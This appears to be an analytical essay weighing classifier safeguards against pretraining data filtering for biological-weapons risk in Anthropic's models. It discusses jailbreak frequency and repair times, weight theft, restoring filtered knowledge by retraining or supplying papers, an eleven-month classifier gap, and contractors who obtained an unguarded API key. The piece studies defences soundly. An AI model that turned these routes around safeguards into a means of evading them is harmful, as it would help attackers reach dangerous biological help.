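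The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, though Anthropic said deploying a new one could take days.

Training on the earlier attacks evidently helped the classifier against later ones that were not in its training data. But both halves came from the same exercise, with the same target questions and many of the same people, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a truly new attack would. Anthropic expected that some future attacks would get around this kind of repair completely. For those, it planned new defences or changes to the system's design, which it thought would take weeks to months. It expected ordinary adjustments to often take one to 10 days.

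The repair also made the classifier block more legitimate biology questions. On biology questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, the false positive rate was already 17.9% before the repair and rose to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reverse the rise by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology. But if each repair makes the classifier stricter and nobody adds those examples, scientists will gradually be able to use the model for less of their work. Refusal rates across all traffic barely reflect these false positives, because few people ask graduate-level biology questions.

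### One day in five to ten

Anthropic didn't expect these repairs to keep Opus 4 free of serious jailbreaks. It predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. That could mean 36 to 73 days a year, which sounds alarming from a company arguing that its safeguards are sufficient.

The company gives reasons for the figure but no calculation. It expected strong jailbreaks to be rare because they are hard to find and because its classifiers block so few subjects that most people have no reason to look for them. It also expected to learn of new ones quickly through its bounties and its monitoring of public forums. But it couldn't bring the figure to zero, because it would always need time to notice a jailbreak and repair the classifier.

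A simple formula shows how these two things combine. If a new public jailbreak appears every T days on average, and each one works for d days before Anthropic closes it, then the share of days with a working jailbreak is

f = d / T

as long as they don't overlap. Suppose each repair takes five days. A share of 10% to 20% then corresponds to a new jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. If Anthropic halved the repair time, or if jailbreaks became half as common, the share would halve too.

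Whether a share of that size is acceptable depends on how an attacker would use the days when a jailbreak works. The novice in Anthropic's main scenario needs help for weeks or months. That person might find a working jailbreak on Monday, lose it by the weekend, and have to wait for another before asking why the next step failed, which would hurt a project that depends on regular troubleshooting. Such interruptions would be much less of a problem for someone who saves up questions and asks them all on one day when a jailbreak works. Anthropic's defense against that person relies partly on the fact that most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse.

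The estimate covers only jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to have a private jailbreak, since they would have to find or buy it well before all the bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online found it. If public jailbreaks proved far more common than expected, Anthropic planned to consider more burdensome defences.

### Changes after launch in 2026

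Anthropic's main public example of a repair after launch concerns hacking, not biology. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users because it couldn't check their nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and restored access on 1 July.

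It is hard to tell how much of those 19 days the classifier took, because Anthropic, the government and other companies were also reviewing the evidence. The episode shows that training a classifier may be the quickest part of a repair when other people have to be satisfied with the result. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, as one would expect from the 2025 trial.

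Anthropic maintained that the technique had revealed no capability that weaker models lacked. It attributed this partly to the wide safety margin around what Fable 5's classifiers block. Many jailbreaks unlock only a little, so if the margin is wide enough, they reach only material that was probably harmless. A universal jailbreak would get past the margin. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, but by then the public had been able to use the model for only about three days.

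In biology, the important change was to loosen the safeguards. Anthropic conceded at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal, and said it would refine them to reduce false positives. It relaxed the biology safeguards in August, roughly two months later. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the update "a careful bet". It took much longer than the few hours in the 2025 trial, but deciding which parts of biology are safe to allow is a broader task than tightening a classifier against a known attack.

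This is the best real evidence for Wei's claim about adaptability, because Anthropic relaxed the classifiers without changing the model.

### Changing what a filtered model knows

A developer can change a data filter quickly too, since *Deep Ignorance* ran its filter in about a day and a half. But the developer has to repeat pretraining to remove more knowledge with the new filter.

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 gives a rough idea of how long that might take. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Repeating the whole of Grok 4's training would take

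(5 × 10²⁶) / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days, before any new safety tests. More chips would shorten this, and a smaller model would need less training. Even a tenth of the time would be two weeks, during which the company couldn't use those chips for anything else. By Anthropic's estimate, it can often adjust a classifier in one to 10 days.

Adding knowledge back to a filtered model takes much less training, so filtering suits a developer that starts strict and relaxes later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. However, once the knowledge is added back, every user of that version could access it.

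A filtered model should also need urgent changes less often. When someone jailbreaks a guarded model, the developer has to repair the classifier, but a jailbreak can't extract a fact that the model never learned. The developer would need a new filter mainly if it discovered that the old one had missed something, or if experts identified another dangerous part of biology. It would then have to start a new training run and guard the old model with a classifier until the new one was ready, whereas a developer already using a classifier could respond to either problem by adding a category to the constitution.

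## Would removal add protection that classifiers cannot give?

A developer can both filter its training data and run classifiers, so having good classifiers isn't by itself a reason to skip filtering. Filtering is worthwhile only if it would stop some attackers who get past the classifier or use the model without one. Anthropic's safeguards report for Claude Opus 4 is useful for checking this because it covers seven ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon.

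### Seven routes to misuse

Anthropic assumes throughout that the attacker needs weeks of help with the kind of weapon the classifiers cover. It doesn't discuss removal, so the last column of this table is inferred from the published filtering experiments.

| Route | Would classifiers help? | Would removal help? |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Yes. Such jailbreaks become rarer, and Anthropic can repair the classifier | Yes. The jailbroken model knows less |
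| A universal jailbreak that the attacker finds and keeps secret | Partly. It is hard to find, but Anthropic can't repair what it hasn't noticed | Yes |
| A secret universal jailbreak that the attacker buys | Partly, for the same reason | Yes |
| An exemption meant for a trusted user | No. The exemption switches them off | Only if exempt users also get the filtered model |
| Stolen weights, used by the thief | No | Yes, until the thief restores the knowledge |
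| Stolen weights, passed on to other people | No | Yes, until somebody restores the knowledge and shares the result |
| Innocent-looking questions that add up to something dangerous | Partly | Little, unless the filter is very broad |

Anthropic worried most about public jailbreaks, which classifiers address well. It thought a lone attacker was unlikely to find a secret jailbreak well before the bounty hunters did. Someone trying to buy one would be even less likely to succeed, because the seller would have to deal only with people who wouldn't report it for a bounty, and the purchase might attract attention.

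That reasoning has since weakened. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entries in Anthropic's bounty programme in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, where the bounty hunters had taken weeks to months. Anthropic can use the system to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. But an attacker with a comparable system would no longer need luck to find a weakness before the bounty hunters did. Removal would still limit what that attacker could get from the model, even if Anthropic never noticed the attack.

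Neither removal nor classifiers do much to stop an attacker who passes the vetting for an exemption or steals a trusted customer's API key. A virology laboratory, for example, has an exemption because it needs a model that knows virology. The developer has to give it one, and anyone who steals the laboratory's key can use that model too.

Innocent-looking questions are also hard for both methods to handle. Anthropic says it designed its classifiers to catch people who try to collect harmful help in harmless pieces, and it considers such attempts unlikely to work. A narrow filter would leave most of those pieces in the model because they are ordinary laboratory knowledge.

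### When someone steals the weights

Removal would most clearly add protection if the model's weights were stolen, because the thief could run the model without the classifiers, monitoring or account bans. Anthropic says that theft would give an attacker "persistent and unfettered access", which its other safeguards are meant to prevent. The stolen copy would still lack any knowledge that had been removed.

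Anthropic responded by trying to make its model weights difficult to steal. It considered six kinds of attack: compromising employees' devices, tampering with suppliers' software, physical break-ins, breaking into cloud servers, expanding limited access into wider access, and copying the data out. Besides limiting how fast data can leave, it began requiring employees who need the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. Company computers run only approved software. Cloud partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, and outside auditors reviewed an early version of the design. At launch, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, just within the 5–10% range its policy had anticipated.

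The standard is meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic justifies this by saying that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to what the excluded attackers can already do.

This argument is reasonable for a state that keeps the weights to itself. It is weaker if the state's copy leaks, because the people who then use it may be the novices the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic considered widespread release unlikely because the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down. But the company may be unable to shut the model down once many people have copies.

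The standard's other large exclusion is insiders. About a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy so that the standard no longer covered theft by employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic regarded the change as minor. A critic objected that outsiders don't know how many employees this exclusion covers, and that lowering a requirement just before having to meet it defeats the purpose of setting one in advance.

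Another critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. An Anthropic employee replied online that the company seemed well protected against the groups it had promised to resist, including partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but are not allowed to access the weights. The employee added that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked those partners. Outsiders can't settle the question because publishing the evidence would help thieves.

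Anthropic has since tightened some of this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the 2026 policy covers insider threats again and recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The policy also recommends the fourth of RAND's five security levels. But Anthropic says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. In May 2026 the company doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It still says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

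Removal would therefore be useful insurance against some thieves, but not all. In the published experiments, people with the right papers could restore much of the missing knowledge with a little retraining, or paste a paper into the conversation. Anyone with enough chips to run a frontier model probably has enough to retrain it a little. If the thief then shares the retrained copy, nobody else has to repeat the work. A stolen model is in much the same position as an open-weight one, and O'Brien, despite having led research on filtering, expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" for open-weight models but won't hold up as models improve.

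### If the monitor is good enough, why filter?

Suppose a developer has a perfect filter. The model's weights contain nothing about biological weapons, its other abilities are intact, and no prompting or retraining on other subjects brings the knowledge back. The model can still search the web, read papers and reason about them, so a novice could ask it to find the relevant research and explain what to do next.

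To prevent this, the developer has to train the model not to use its tools that way or monitor what it does. If the monitor can recognise dangerous help that the model has put together from papers, it should be equally good at recognising the same help recalled from training, because the output is the same. A developer therefore isn't safe without such a monitor, even with a perfect filter, and doesn't need the filter once it has the monitor. On this view, money spent on filtering would be better spent on the monitor.

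Someone made roughly this argument online in defence of Jerry Wei's post. Its first half is sound, because the open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* make it hard to deny that a developer that filters also needs to monitor.

The second half works only if the monitor is always running and catches everything. The UK's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried, so none of those systems meets that standard. When a jailbreak gets through, an unfiltered model can answer from memory. A filtered model has to find the right papers first and then interpret them with less background knowledge, and a novice is unlikely to notice if it misreads them. These extra steps also take time, which gives the slower monitors more to examine.

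The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layers of AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None of these fully prevents infection, but together they reduce it substantially. Vaccines are still worth using even though people also need to wash their hands.

### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic's classifiers have also had a real gap in coverage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened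 out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached reviewers. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

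In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic fixed the flaw the day it learned of it from an outside tip.

Anthropic's 2025 report mentioned in a footnote that its output classifiers could go down. The company considered such a period worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, but expected it to be rare. In fact, a single wrong setting disabled two layers of protection at once for most of a year. That mistake could not have put filtered knowledge back into the model, so the incident supports removal better than any argument about hypothetical attackers.

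The same incident also slightly weakens the case for removal. Anthropic found no harm from 133 million unguarded exchanges, so removal might have prevented nothing. But the users were paid contractors who mostly had short conversations, so this is weak evidence of what a determined attacker would do with the same access.

### How much would a second layer reduce the risk?

The usual arithmetic for layers is simple. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as a product: if layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, then the attack succeeds with probability

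m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × …

If safety techniques fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual failure rates, which shrinks very fast as techniques are added. In an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), stacking techniques reduces the chance of failure from one in 100 to one in 10 billion. The paper then examines whether safety techniques tend to fail together, which would make the reduction smaller.

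Let b be the chance that an attacker gets past the classifier for as long as a weapons project needs, and h the chance that the model can then give enough help for the project to succeed. The risk from one attacker is b × h. The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured either probability for a real project.

| Invented case | b | h | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model behind a classifier | 10% | 50% | 5% |
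| Filtered model behind a classifier, no outside documents | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Filtered model behind a classifier, with search tools | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Full model, stolen | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Filtered model, stolen, knowledge not restored | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Filtered model, stolen, with tools or retraining | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Filtering cuts the risk by four fifths if the model has to rely on what it learned in training, but by only a fifth if tools restore most of the knowledge. In the second case, a developer could reduce the risk more by improving the classifier, since halving b to 5% would bring the full model's risk down to 2.5%. But a better classifier would not reduce the risk from a stolen copy, where b is 100% however good the classifier was.

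Theft also matters more as classifiers improve. Suppose that one attacker in 100 has a stolen copy of the full model and the rest face the classifier. The average risk is

0.99 × 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 5.45%,

and less than a tenth of it comes from theft. If the developer reduces b to 1%, the total falls to about 1%, and theft accounts for half of that. Even a perfect classifier couldn't touch that half, so the developer would need better security or a model that knows less.

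The multiplication also assumes that getting past the classifier is independent of how much help the attacker then gets. This is doubtful, because people who are good at finding jailbreaks may also be better at finding the right papers. If h were 30% for them instead of 10%, the filtered model without search tools would carry a risk of 3% instead of 1%.

A developer could create another shared weakness by using one list of dangerous subjects to build both the filter and the classifier. If its experts left a route to a weapon off the list, both layers would miss it. This is a practical concern because Chen and colleagues trained their filter by much the same method as Anthropic's classifiers. Having separate teams work from separate lists would reduce the risk but cost more.

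### Weeks of guidance, one conversation, or an expert

The value of removal also depends on who the attacker is. These figures are invented too, and in every case the attacker can use search tools.

| Attacker | Chance of getting past the classifier | Chance of enough help: full model | Chance of enough help: filtered model | Risk: full model | Risk: filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who needs weeks of guidance | 2% | 50% | 30% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
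| Novice who needs one short exchange | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Expert | 20% | 20% | 18% | 4.0% | 3.6% |

Classifiers work well against a novice who needs weeks of guidance, because Anthropic has time to repair them during the project. Removal would still help, because a novice doesn't know which papers to ask for, but classifiers leave less risk for it to reduce. The novice was Anthropic's main scenario in 2025, and if that scenario covers most of the danger, relying on classifiers was sensible.

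Someone who needs only one good plan can wait until a public jailbreak works, and repairs and monitoring will then come too late to stop the answer. Removal helps more in this case because it is already in place when the person asks, and the model has only one session to find the missing information. That advantage will shrink as models get faster at research. Still, removal is one of the few measures that might have strengthened Anthropic's weaker protection against short exchanges.

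Experts gain little from the facts that filtering removes, because they already know many of them, can give the model the relevant papers, and can spot its mistakes. They probably want help with analysis and planning, which filtering barely affects. Their questions also look like ordinary research, so a classifier can't easily block them without also blocking questions from legitimate scientists.

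Anthropic treats expert-backed teams as a separate threat, with a higher threshold. The Next Web reports that in 2026 Anthropic changed this threshold from a model being able to "significantly help" such teams to being able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give these teams significant help but don't meet the new threshold. If a model does, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses of the model, and to recommend policies for detecting and responding to such attacks early. It doesn't mention removing knowledge from the model. Forgoing removal may sacrifice little protection against this threat, because a filter that removed what an expert wants would also have to remove most of advanced biology.
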